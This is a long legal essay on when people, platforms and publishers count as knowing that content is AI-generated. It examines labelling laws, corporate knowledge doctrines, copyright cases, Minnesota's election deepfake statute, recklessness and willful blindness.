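People often want better evidence when a mistake would have serious consequences. Thomson gives the example of someone who asks whether there is cold chicken in the icebox. If you put some there this morning, you can say that you know there is, because the worst that can happen is a wasted trip to the kitchen. But if a wrong answer would lead to something terrible for the other person, you ought to get up and look.

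Her rule concerns when a person may say "I know". Saying it invites others to rely on your word, so you should weigh what they would lose by relying on a falsehood against what they would lose by ignoring a truth. The more the first loss exceeds the second, the surer you must be. In her view, the danger of burglars changes what you may acceptably say, but not whether you know about the chicken.

Some philosophers go further and make knowledge itself depend on the knower's practical situation, a view that Enoch and colleagues associate with John Hawthorne. This would have odd results under New York's law. A shop owner who wrongly labels a real model as synthetic may offend her and mislead customers. If he wrongly leaves off the label, he risks a penalty that is five times as high for a repeat violation. If knowledge depended on balancing these losses, the size of the penalty would help determine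 whether he had the knowledge required to impose it, and a repeat offender would need less evidence to count as knowing. Two shops could have the same picture with the same caption, and only the one with a previous violation would have actual knowledge.

Thomson's version avoids this problem and also fits the magazine editor's case. She may be confident enough in a watermark result to hold the article back for a day, which does the freelancer little harm, but telling other editors "I know he used AI" could destroy his livelihood. She can instead tell them that a test detected a watermark and give its false-positive rate, so they can judge how far to rely on it.

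## Whose knowledge counts inside an organisation

The shoe-shop owner who read his agency's email could act on what he had learned. In a larger organisation, one part may hold the information while another makes the decision. Suppose a video platform runs a detector on every upload. One clip gets a score of 0.93 for "AI-made", the score goes into a log, and no employee reads it. A rule requires platforms to label any video they know is AI-made. The clip is AI-made and the platform never labels it, so whether the company broke the rule depends on whether the unread score counts as knowing.

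### From the employee to the employer

American federal courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their jobs as known to their employer. The criminal case *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) concerned a rule requiring banks to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer handed one teller several cheques and left with more than that in cash, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that if any employee knew, as part of the job, that such withdrawals needed a report, the bank knew it too.

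By that rule, if dealing with the agency was part of the bookkeeper's job, the shoe shop probably knew that the woman in its picture was AI-generated once the bookkeeper opened the agency's email, even though she never told the owner. (New York's courts could adopt a narrower rule for the state's own statute.) The video platform would likewise know the clip's origin as soon as a moderator on shift learned it.

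British courts developed a stricter test, the identification doctrine, under which a company knows only what its "directing mind and will" knows. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) contrasts it with the wider American approach. Under the British test the moderator's knowledge would not count, because he doesn't run the company. A court could therefore attribute less knowledge to a large platform than to a small shop whose owner reads his own email.

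### Adding up what several people know

Suppose an engineer at the platform knows from tests that clips scoring above 0.9 are nearly always AI-made, but she never looks at individual clips. A moderator sees the clip's score of 0.93 but thinks it measures picture quality. Neither knows that the clip is AI-made, though anyone with both pieces of information would have good grounds to conclude that it is.

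The judge in the Bank of New England case told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge. If employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew them all. The bank objected that this would convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The appeals court replied that the instruction was "not only proper but necessary" because companies divide knowledge into compartments. By this reasoning, the platform knows about the clip.

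The decision supports pooling less strongly than it appears to, because the jury also had to find that the bank had broken the law wilfully, either through a particular employee or through flagrant indifference as an organisation. There was also good evidence against individuals, including a former teller's testimony that a head teller knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer".

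Another federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2010), rejected pooling in a case under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who knowingly submit false claims for government money. SAIC, a contractor advising the US nuclear regulator, had promised to avoid conflicts of interest and had allegedly hidden some. The trial judge told jurors to combine what all SAIC's employees knew into "one collective pool of information". The appeals court set aside about $6.5 million in trebled damages and penalties because the instruction let jurors find that SAIC had the required knowledge even if no employee was aware of both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts.

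The D.C. Circuit's rejection of pooling still left the government a possible case against a contractor whose structure kept it from learning the truth. The Act defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, and the government can try to prove either one. New York's advertising law mentions only actual knowledge, so without pooling, a company that split up its information might escape liability unless a court read willful blindness into the statute. Pooling, however, would penalise a company for an honest failure to connect two facts, which is negligence at most. Penalising that company fits the words "actual knowledge" worse than letting the other escape, because nobody there knew what the two facts together showed.

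### A score that nobody read

Neither decision covers the unread score, because attribution and pooling both start from what employees know, and no employee knows anything about this clip. To apply either one, a court would have to treat the detector as an employee. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, point out that an AI system is legally property, with no rights or duties of its own. They propose using its behaviour as evidence about the people who built and deployed it. On that view, the log is evidence that people at the platform chose to score every upload, keep the scores and have nobody look at them. That may show carelessness or something worse, but it doesn't show that anyone knew about the clip.

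The platform's position is weaker if it acts on the scores. Suppose its staff have programmed the site to withhold advertising from any clip that scores above 0.9, because advertisers dislike AI videos. The staff still know only that most such clips are AI-made, as the advertiser with the stock library knew about his thousand faces. But they decided in advance to treat them all as AI-made when that suited the business. A court would have good reason to hold the company to that decision for labelling too, because otherwise a company could avoid knowing a fact by automating every use of it.

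### Measuring what a company could find out

Perrier would drop the requirement that a person be aware of the fact. The proposal builds on extended cognition, a philosophical theory on which a notebook or a phone can be part of its owner's mind. A company's databases and AI tools would then be part of the company's mind, and what it knows would depend on how quickly and reliably it can get an answer out of them. Each available search gets a score:

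s = (1 − ε) / (1 + T/τ)

T is the amount of resources the search is expected to use, such as time. τ is a reference time that suits the context, and ε is the search's total error rate, which combines the chances of retrieving the wrong material, of an AI misstating it, and of the final check going wrong. A company has constructive knowledge of a fact if its best available search scores above some threshold, even if nobody ran that search. For actual knowledge, the company must have run the search, and the score must pass a higher threshold after a cautious allowance for error. The formula doesn't require a person to read the result.

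The platform has already run its detector on the clip, so under this proposal it may have actual knowledge. Suppose the platform can look up the result in two seconds, the reference time is an hour, and the detector misjudged 4 per cent of 1,000 test clips. The lookup time barely affects the score. To allow for luck in the test, Perrier adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the measured error rate, where n is the number of test items and 1 − δ is the desired confidence. At 95 per cent confidence this adds 3.9 percentage points, giving a score of 0.92. With 10,000 test clips and the same measured error rate, it adds only 1.2 points, giving 0.95.

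If a court set the threshold at 0.94, the company that tested its detector on 10,000 clips would count as knowing about the video, but the one that tested on 1,000 would not. A company could avoid actual knowledge by testing less. Perrier treats a failure to test properly as evidence of recklessness, but recklessness is not enough under a rule that covers only actual knowledge.

The formula also doesn't directly use the 0.93. It rates the detector in general, so clips scoring 0.93 and 0.55 would get the same s. Perrier does say that the law shouldn't credit a raw score until someone has calibrated it, meaning that about 93 per cent of the items scoring 0.93 really are AI-made. But calibration depends on the base rate. If the company calibrated its detector on a test set that was half AI-made, and only one upload in twenty is AI-made, the chance that the clip is AI-made falls from 93 to 41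 per cent, and the company would "know" something that is probably false. Perrier asks for tests that mirror real use, which would solve the problem only if the platform has a good estimate of its base rate.

A more basic flaw is that speed can make up for unreliability. An infallible search that takes exactly the reference time scores 0.5, and so does an instant coin toss, which gives no knowledge. Somebody must also choose the reference time and the thresholds, and those choices would decide most cases. The supporting experiment is a toy simulation of two imaginary firms, with 62 invented documents and four questions.

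The measure is more convincing for constructive knowledge than for actual knowledge. Whether a reasonably diligent company would have found something out depends on how cheap and reliable the search was. It is much harder to accept that a company actually knew a fact no one in it had noticed.

### What it proves that an employee watched

Now suppose a moderator watched the clip. Courts have dealt with a similar question in copyright law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects websites from damages for infringing material that their users upload. A site can lose this protection if it doesn't promptly remove a video once it knows that the video infringes copyright, or knows facts that make the infringement apparent ("red flag" knowledge).

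The Second Circuit's *Capitol Records v. Vimeo* (2025) concerned 281 videos containing music by the plaintiffs' artists. Employees of the video site had interacted with each one, for instance by commenting on it or featuring it prominently. The record companies still had to show that the employees knew a video was infringing, or knew facts that would have made this obvious to an ordinary person with no special knowledge of music or copyright law. They couldn't, because a person watching a video can't usually tell whether its maker had a licence for the song or a defence of fair use.

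The same litigation includes a close parallel to the unread score. In 2013 the trial court ruled for Vimeo on 144 other videos because nothing in the record showed that employees had viewed them, according to its later opinion in *Capital Records, LLC v. Vimeo, LLC*. Having the videos on its own servers didn't give the company knowledge of their infringing content.

Viewing seems necessary in this kind of case, but not sufficient. For AI-made video, the test would treat a moderator who watched a swimmer with three arms very differently from one who watched a realistic street interview. A score of 0.93 beside the interview would matter only if the moderator had been told what the number meant.

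### What a notice adds

A company can also learn about content from an outsider's report. The largest recent case about such reports is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired MarkMonitor, a firm whose software traces illegal copying to particular internet connections. MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices over about two years.

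Cox warned subscribers after a second infringement notice, suspended them after further ones, and considered cutting them off after 13. By Sony's count, it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98 per cent of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

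All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service for that purpose. The copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers will infringe, and doing too little about it, is not enough. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, Ochoa (2026) writes that the majority seemed to reject an older test that required only knowledge and a material contribution.

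Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the majority should have kept liability for aiding and abetting, in which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person, may count as intending to help. But she thought Cox knew too little for that inference, because each notice identified only an internet connection, and the infringer could have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

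Her point about what a notice conveys also applies to reports of AI content. A notice that a particular video is AI-made identifies the item, which is more than Cox learned about its users, but it establishes only that someone has made that claim. If the sender relied on a detector, the notice is no more reliable than that detector's verdict. The sender could even have used the same software as the platform and got the same 0.93. The platform would then have a stronger claim to ignorance of its own score than of the same score in an email that an employee had opened.

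The ruling covers only contributory liability for copyright infringement. The U.S. Supreme Court had declined to review the separate claim of vicarious liability, which concerns someone who profits from infringement they could supervise. The decision also does not interpret laws under which knowledge itself triggers a duty. For example, New York still requires advertisers to label synthetic performers they know about, whatever they intend.

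### A deadline that starts on receipt

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 US federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, avoids most of these difficulties. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of receiving a valid request from the person shown. The request must be written and signed, and must include enough information to find the image, a good-faith statement that it was published without consent, and contact details. The Act covers both genuine images and AI-made images of real people, so the platform doesn't have to work out which it has received.

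The 48-hour deadline runs from when the platform receives the request. If the request sits unopened in an inbox all weekend, the platform can't argue that no employee knew about it. This makes the duty easy to enforce, but it leaves little time to check whether the request is truthful. The Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful, so a cautious platform will usually take the image down.

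The platform's knowledge matters again only in its further duty to make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". Perrier's measure works well here. Software can match the digital fingerprints of exact copies in seconds with almost no mistakes, far more reliably than any detector can identify AI origin. A platform that didn't look could therefore hardly call its ignorance reasonable.

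### Whether companies would stop scanning

One objection to treating detector scores as knowledge is that companies would stop producing them. Suppose a platform receives a million videos a month, of which 50,000 are AI-made. Its detector flags 80 per cent of the AI-made videos and 1 per cent of the others, giving 40,000 correct flags and 9,500 mistaken ones. If each flag counted as actual knowledge and the platform did nothing, it would break the labelling rule 40,000 times a month, whereas without the detector it would not break the rule at all.

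The platform could avoid the violations by labelling everything the detector flags, but it would then falsely label 9,500 genuine videos. It could also have people check the flags. At two minutes a video, that would take 1,650 hours a month, or about ten full-time reviewers, and the Vimeo decision suggests that many of them couldn't tell by looking which videos were genuine. A platform with no duty to scan might well decide not to use the detector at all.

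Counting only the scores that employees have read would not remove the problem. The platform could keep scanning for its own purposes, but it would have a reason to keep its staff away from the log. (Deliberately staying ignorant may amount to willful blindness.)

Copyright law offers a better arrangement. Under the DMCA, a website that discovers an infringing video keeps its protection if it removes the video promptly, so a company that is prepared to act can safely look for infringement. Vimeo used software to pick out videos that might break its rules, had staff review them, and still kept its protection. That should reassure other platforms, although music companies brought the case in 2009 and the appeal wasn't decided until 2025.

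Cox shows the opposite risk. Justice Sotomayor warned that the company is now free to abandon its system of warnings, because ignoring notices no longer exposes it to any realistic liability. When knowledge has no legal consequences, a company can investigate without legal risk but has little reason to do so.

A labelling rule could therefore treat a high score as a reason to check rather than as knowledge. A score above a tested threshold would set a deadline for review, and a platform that met the deadline would not be liable for mistakes the detector or an honest reviewer made. This would remove the penalty for scanning, but platforms that don't scan would still need another reason to start, such as a legal duty.

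## Recklessness and "should have known"

Lawmakers who think an actual-knowledge rule lets too many people escape liability can require only recklessness or the even lower standard of constructive knowledge ("should have known"). Minnesota has used both standards in the same election law, a year apart.

### Minnesota's change of wording

Since August 2023 it has been a crime in Minnesota to spread a "deep fake" close to an election without the consent of the person depicted and with the intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The original statute, *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence an Election* (Minnesota Legislature, 2023), applied to anyone who "knows or reasonably should know that the item being disseminated is a deep fake". In March 2024 a Minnesota Senate committee recommended deleting "reasonably should know" (Minnesota Senate, 2024). Since 1 July 2024 the statute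 has applied to anyone who "knows or acts with reckless disregard about whether" the item is a deep fake (Minnesota Legislature, *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*).

A first offence can bring 90 days in prison and a $1,000 fine, and a repeat offence within five years can bring five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Since 2024, a convicted candidate for state or local office also forfeits the nomination or the office.

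The law covers pictures, film and sound, but not written articles, so the magazine editor's flagged article couldn't break it, even if the article contained an invented quotation from a candidate. But her photograph could break it. Suppose the photograph shows a candidate for mayor taking an envelope of cash, an image generator made it, and she prints it a month before the election because she wants him to lose.

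| What the editor knew or did | 2023 wording | Wording since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The freelancer told her that he had generated the picture, and she believed him | Guilty | Guilty |
| She saw that the shop signs were gibberish, thought an AI might well have made the picture, and printed it | Guilty | Guilty, if the risk she saw was large enough |
| She never looked at the signs, though a careful picture editor would have | Probably guilty | Not guilty |
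| She obtained a convincing original file and believed it | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The 2024 amendment removed liability for the editor in the third row and for the many people who share a video without thinking about where it came from.

The 2023 wording may catch fewer people than it suggests, because the law defines a deep fake as an item so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it. It is hard to see how a reasonable person should have known from such an item alone that it was fake. The wording could mainly catch people who had some other clue, such as a label on the original post, a published fact-check or a picture editor's training. A prosecutor who relied on the gibberish signs would also have had to be careful, because if any reader could have spotted them, the picture might not be a deep fake under the law.

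### A parody without its label

The law's main test in court began with a video whose maker and sharer were in very different positions. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a political commentator, posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He put "PARODY" in the title and added a notice that the sound or visuals had been significantly edited. Elon Musk, who owns the social network X, shared the video without the parody label or the notice. Mary Franson, a Minnesota legislator, then shared Musk's post.

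Kohls and Franson sued, arguing that the law violates the US Constitution's First Amendment guarantee of free speech. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Kohls lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because no reasonable person would think his labelled videos were real. Franson had standing because a reasonable person might believe the version without the label, but she had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction against the law, which she had voted for.

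The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld this decision on 9 February 2026 without ruling on whether the law is constitutional. Its opinion, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* reproduces at length, sets out the 2023 wording, "knows or reasonably should know", as the relevant text. The judges mistakenly wrote that the 2024 amendments "altered only the timing and penalty provisions". The amendments also changed the required state of mind, which the district court had listed as one of three changes.

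The mistake probably didn't affect the outcome. Franson argued that the amended law gave her a new reason to sue, and a change that makes the crime harder to commit would not have helped her. But the opinion is not a reliable source for the mental state that Minnesota now requires. Other accounts of the law differ from the opinion, and from each other, on whether carelessness is a crime. The Minnesota Secretary of State's public guide, *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024), gave the older "should have known" test, while MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, written for the advertising trade, said that the sharer must have known.

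Kohls's lawyers asked the full Eighth Circuit to rehear the case. In the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026), they objected that the law has no exception for parody or disclaimers, and that the word "parody" appeared only in the video's title, which many reposts left out. The court refused, and according to the institute's page on the case, *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), the lawsuit is on hold for possible coordination with another challenge.

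Neither court had to decide what Franson knew about the video. Suppose a voter who had never heard of Kohls reposted Musk's version to hurt Harris. Under the 2023 wording, a prosecutor could have argued that the lines were so absurd that a reasonable person would have looked for the original, which carried the label. Under the present wording, the prosecutor would have to show that the voter realised the voice might be fake.

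The same lawsuit produced an example of carelessness without suspicion. The state's expert on deepfakes, Professor Jeff Hancock, used ChatGPT to help prepare his declaration, which cited a journal article that doesn't exist. He knew he had used AI but hadn't reviewed the text closely enough to notice the false citation. The judge excluded the declaration. The election law doesn't cover citations, but if it did, "reasonably should know" would have described him well, while "reckless disregard" would have required proof that he had doubts and ignored them.

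### Whether a platform is reckless about what its users post

X Corp., which runs X, brought the other challenge. To have standing, it needed to show that it was in real danger of breaking the law, so it had an interest in arguing that it might spread deepfakes at least recklessly. In December 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino found that X hadn't shown it had ever received a report of a deepfake through its own technology or its outside partners, and she couldn't conclude that it spread deepfakes knowingly or with reckless disregard. Goldman (2025) prints extracts from her ruling in *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*.

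X must surely be aware that some of its users post deepfakes, as Cox was aware that some of its subscribers copied music illegally, but the judge looked for more specific awareness. If other courts follow her, a platform will be reckless only about items that a report or scan has brought to its attention. The older wording would have given the state a better argument, since a company with X's resources could have found many deepfakes by looking.

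Even so, the separate intent requirement may matter more to platforms than the wording about knowledge. The judge found that X was "agnostic" about why users share such videos, and X's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the company had no intent to injure a candidate, as MediaPost reported. A platform that ignored a hundred accurate reports would be reckless about the videos' origin, but it would not be guilty unless it also wanted to sway the election.

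The ruling dealt only with X's claim that Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for users' posts, overrides Minnesota's statute. The constitutional claims had been on hold since July 2025, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). X then amended its complaint, and Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reported that Minnesota's attorney general has asked the judge to dismiss it, again arguing that X faces no credible threat of prosecution.

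### Two meanings of "reckless"

In American defamation law, "reckless disregard" is narrower than recklessness under the Model Penal Code. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a public official can win damages for a false statement only if the publisher knew it was false or acted with reckless disregard of whether it was.

*St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) explained the phrase. A candidate in Louisiana had read a union member's sworn answers aloud on television without checking the story with anyone else. The answers falsely implied that a deputy sheriff had taken money from a union leader. The Court ruled for the candidate, because the deputy had to show that the candidate "in fact entertained serious doubts as to the truth of his publication". It didn't matter whether a reasonably prudent person would have investigated. Justice White acknowledged that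 the test might seem to put "a premium on ignorance", but thought that a stricter one would discourage people from criticising officials.

A publisher can't win just by swearing that he believed the story. Juries may infer that he had doubts if he relied on an unverified anonymous phone call, if the story was wildly improbable, or if he had obvious reasons to distrust his source. The magazine editor's freelancer is a stranger to her, which is slight evidence that she had doubts, and the missing origin record adds almost no evidence of that.

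Failing to investigate is different from avoiding the truth on purpose, as the Court held in *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989). An Ohio newspaper had reported a woman's claim that a candidate for judge had offered her and her sister jobs and a trip in return for their help in discrediting his opponent. The paper interviewed several people but not the sister, who was the witness best placed to settle the matter. Nobody at the paper listened to a tape recording that the candidate had supplied. The justices upheld a $200,000 award because the jury could infer that the paper had chosen not to learn the truth. The editor would be in a similar position if the freelancer had attached the original file to his email and she had decided not to open it. (It would be willful blindness only if she also thought the picture very probably artificial.)

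The two meanings give different results when the editor has noticed a moderate risk. If she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that an AI made the candidate's picture, she may be reckless under the Code because the potential harm is so serious. She probably isn't reckless under the defamation test, which the Court also described in *Garrison v. Louisiana* (1964) as a high degree of awareness of "probable falsity", because a one-in-five chance doesn't make falsity probable. Minnesota's legislature used the phrase from defamation law in a criminal statute, where the Code's meaning would be more usual. The rulings in *Kohls* and *X Corp.* don't settle which meaning applies.

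Defamation law also concerns falsity, not AI origin. Knowing that a picture of a bribe is AI-generated is nearly the same as knowing it is false, but an editor can be certain that a chatbot wrote an accurate article without doubting that it is true.

The standard also depends on who is in the picture. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), states may let private individuals win defamation cases by showing only that the publisher was negligent. If the man with the envelope were a local builder instead of a candidate, the editor could owe damages because she should have known.

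### Why carelessness may be too little for a speech crime

*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) helps explain why "reasonably should know" was in trouble from the start. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and a Colorado court convicted him because a reasonable person would have found them threatening. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this wasn't enough, because the First Amendment requires the state to show that he "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would see his messages as threats of violence.

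The justices accepted that the Constitution does not protect real threats, whatever the speaker is thinking. But they worried that if people could go to prison for misjudging how a reasonable person would take their words, some would keep quiet about things they have every right to say. The Court declined to require more than recklessness because a stricter standard would let too many people who make threats go free.

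The governor of Minnesota signed the deepfake law in May 2023, the Supreme Court decided *Counterman* in June, and the law took effect in August. The decision concerned threats, so it doesn't directly govern election videos. But political speech usually gets the strongest protection, and it would be odd if a state could imprison someone for carelessly sharing a fake campaign video but not for a carelessly worded threat. The best reply is that *Gertz* allows negligence in private defamation cases, but that rule concerns damages, not prison. The 2024 wording is much easier to defend, whether or not the legislature had *Counterman* in mind.

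Requiring recklessness may still not be enough for a law to survive in court. California's election deepfake law required at least reckless disregard for the truth, but a federal judge permanently blocked it in August 2025 because, in the ruling's words as quoted by Goldman, it discriminated "based on content, viewpoint, and speaker". Changing the knowledge requirement doesn't resolve that objection. A court blocked Hawaii's version the following January.

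By contrast, a separate 2026 Minnesota law requires no proof of fault. It lets the attorney general seek up to $500,000 from a technology company each time the company lets a user create a fake nude image with its service. Musk is fighting this law too. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, expects that the Eighth Circuit may use the case to decide what state of mind AI companies must have before a state can hold them liable.

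### Fake reviews

Carelessness is a more common basis for liability in commerce. A Federal Trade Commission rule on consumer reviews, in force since October 2024, forbids a business from buying reviews of its own products that it "knew or should have known" were fake, for instance because the reviewer doesn't exist or never used the product. A business that writes or sells such a review breaks the rule regardless of what it knew. The rule doesn't make a shop responsible in this way for reviews it merely hosts on its website or receives after inviting all its customers to comment.

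Here the question is whether the business should have known that the reviews were false, not that AI wrote them. Suppose one of the shoe shops buys 200 glowing reviews from a broker, and a detector flags 60 of them. Even Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5 per cent of restaurant reviews under 50 words in Jabarian and Imas's test, so about five of the 60 flags might be mistakes. The owner can be fairly sure that AI wrote most of the others. But a real customer may have asked a chatbot to tidy up a real opinion, and a person paid by the broker may have invented the 140 that passed. If all 200 arrived overnight at $3 each, from a broker who never asked for a list of customers, those facts are much better evidence than the detector's result of what the owner should have known.

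### The diligent operator

EU law has a test that falls between recklessness and carelessness. A website that hosts users' content isn't liable for illegal material if it doesn't know about the material or about facts that make the illegality apparent, and acts quickly once it does. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), a case about counterfeit and other infringing goods, the EU Court of Justice held that a host loses this protection if it was aware of facts from which "a diligent economic operator should have identified the illegality".

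The host must actually know the facts, but what it should conclude from them is judged by a diligent operator's standards. This test would cover the editor if she saw the gibberish signs and read a detector's flag but failed to draw the conclusion a diligent editor would. Minnesota's present wording would not, because she never considered the risk. If she had never looked at the signs or run the detector, the European test would not cover her, though Minnesota's 2023 wording might have.

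This is a sensible compromise where the evidence is a score that few people understand. It doesn't require anyone to scan everything, and EU law separately bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what users post. But a person who already has the evidence isn't excused for interpreting it badly. The Court's examples of how a host may become aware include its own investigations and outside notices, so a video platform's scores could count. It isn't clear, though, that a score in a log no employee has read makes the company "aware". An imprecise or unsupported notice doesn't automatically remove the host's protection from liability, but national courts have to take it into account.

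A post may be illegal for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. A diligent operator who concludes that a video is AI-made has found illegal content only if the law forbids that particular video.

### How likely an AI origin has to be

None of these tests includes a percentage. A simple calculation shows how much the answer depends on what could go wrong and how easily the person could have found out.

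Let p be the probability that the picture is AI-made, H the harm from printing it if it is AI-made, c the cost of a check, and r the share of fakes that the check would catch. Checking prevents an expected harm of p × r × H, so printing without a check is careless once p is greater than c / (rH). Suppose that a check catches 80 per cent of fakes. Asking the freelancer for the original file costs $10 of the editor's time, and a forensic examination costs $500. A fake picture of a village flower show does $40 of harm, the cost of a correction, while the fake picture of the bribe does $200,000.

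| Picture | Careless not to ask for the file above | Careless not to order an examination above |
|---|---|---|
| Flower show | 31% | Never |
| Candidate taking cash | 0.006% | 0.3% |

So a one-in-five chance doesn't oblige the editor to do anything about the flower show, but it is more than 60 times the level at which she should pay for an expert to examine the candidate's picture. Even if she were on deadline and waiting for the freelancer's reply meant holding the page at a cost of $2,000, the threshold for asking about the candidate would rise only to about 1.3 per cent.

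The dollar figures are invented, and nobody can reliably price a damaged election. The thresholds also show only when printing is careless, and recklessness requires more. A one-in-16,000 chance isn't a substantial risk, however cheap the email is. But printing the candidate's picture after noticing a one-in-twenty chance that it is AI-made should be enough, because the expected harm is then $10,000, a thousand times the cost of an email. Under the defamation test, a one-in-twenty chance falls far short of serious doubt.

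Checking can mean she is no longer reckless, even if it doesn't settle whether the picture is AI-made. Suppose she starts with a 20 per cent chance that it is, and the picture passes a check that catches 80 per cent of fakes and never flags a genuine picture. The chance then falls to about 5 per cent. She has not ignored the risk, though with so much at stake she may still need to do more.

If she can't check before polling day, she has to weigh the harm of printing a fake against what voters lose if she holds back a genuine picture of a bribe. If the two were equally bad, she could justify printing whenever the picture was more likely genuine than not. She could also print it with a prominent warning that it may be AI-made. By the reasoning in *Kohls*, that might take the picture outside Minnesota's definition, but if the picture is genuine, the warning would give the candidate an excuse.

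Recklessness depends on the risk the editor was aware of, and the discussion so far assumes that her estimate of it is about right. Suppose that an image detector flags the candidate's picture and that seven in ten such flags are correct. An editor who knows this and prints the picture anyway is reckless. An editor who ignores the flag because she has read, and sincerely believes, that detectors are worthless is only careless, and carelessness of this kind has not been a crime in Minnesota since July 2024. To convict her, a prosecutor would need evidence of what she thought, such as a message telling a colleague that the picture was probably fake but too good to drop. In 2023, when the well-known tools flagged most of the TOEFL essays, a jury might well have believed her claim to distrust all detectors. That claim becomes harder to believe, at least for text, as the best detectors' low error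 rates become better known.

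## Willful blindness when the test may be wrong

An editor who ignores a flag because she sincerely thinks detectors are worthless is careless at most. Another editor might not run the detector because she is almost certain that an AI made the article and doesn't want to see a result that would force her to admit it. She can say that she didn't know, since she never confirmed her belief, but under the doctrine of willful blindness a court can treat her as if she knew.

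English judges developed the doctrine of willful blindness in the nineteenth century for people who could easily have found out the truth. A classic example is an innkeeper who believes that guests are gambling in his back room and deliberately stays out, though he would see them if he opened the door. Using an AI detector is less reliable than looking into a room, so someone who avoids it can plausibly say that they wouldn't have learned anything from it.

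### The copied fryer

The leading American case is about a deep fryer. SEB, a French company, invented one whose outside stays cool, and obtained a US patent in 1991. Six years later the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. SEB had made that fryer for a foreign market, so it carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether it could sell its design in America, but didn't tell him that the design was a copy. He failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a letter saying that the fryer didn't infringe any of the patents he had found.

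SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing other companies to infringe its patent. Inducement requires knowing that the other companies' acts infringe. There was no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998, when Sunbeam told it that SEB had gone to court. The federal appeals court for patents still ruled for SEB, because it thought that Pentalpha had deliberately disregarded a known risk that a patent existed, and that this was a form of actual knowledge.

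In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (Global-Tech is Pentalpha's parent company), the US Supreme Court rejected that test but still ruled for SEB, by eight votes to one. Justice Alito wrote that a willfully blind person must "subjectively believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists" and must take "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". The appeals court's test was too loose on both points, because a known risk may be small and a person can be indifferent to a risk without trying to stay ignorant. In Alito's view, requiring both the belief and the action makes willful blindness a clearly stricter standard than recklessness or negligence.

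Pentalpha met the stricter test. It had researched the market and thought SEB's technology valuable enough to copy. Its chief executive, John Sham, held many US patents and knew that goods for foreign markets usually lack US markings. The justices gave most weight to his withholding information from the lawyer, because they could think of no motive for this except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability". Asked whether the lawyer would have done better with that information, Sham answered only that a patent search isn't an easy job.

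Pentalpha had paid a professional to search, and he reported finding nothing. That check didn't help Pentalpha, because the company had withheld the one fact that would have made the search likely to succeed.

Justice Kennedy, the lone dissenter, objected that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges shouldn't extend a statute by analogy. He also thought the doctrine unnecessary, since a jury can often infer actual knowledge from someone's efforts to avoid proof, and the law often treats a judgement of probability as knowledge. More importantly for AI detection, he objected that a person can believe something is highly probable and still conclude that it isn't so.

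### Whether a person has to do anything to stay ignorant

Kennedy had made a similar argument 35 years earlier as a judge on the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, when he dissented in *United States v. Jewell* (1976). A stranger in a Tijuana bar had offered Jewell $100 to drive a car across the border. Jewell's friend refused the job because it "didn't sound right", but Jewell took it. He looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, where he noticed an empty space but didn't investigate it. Customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat.

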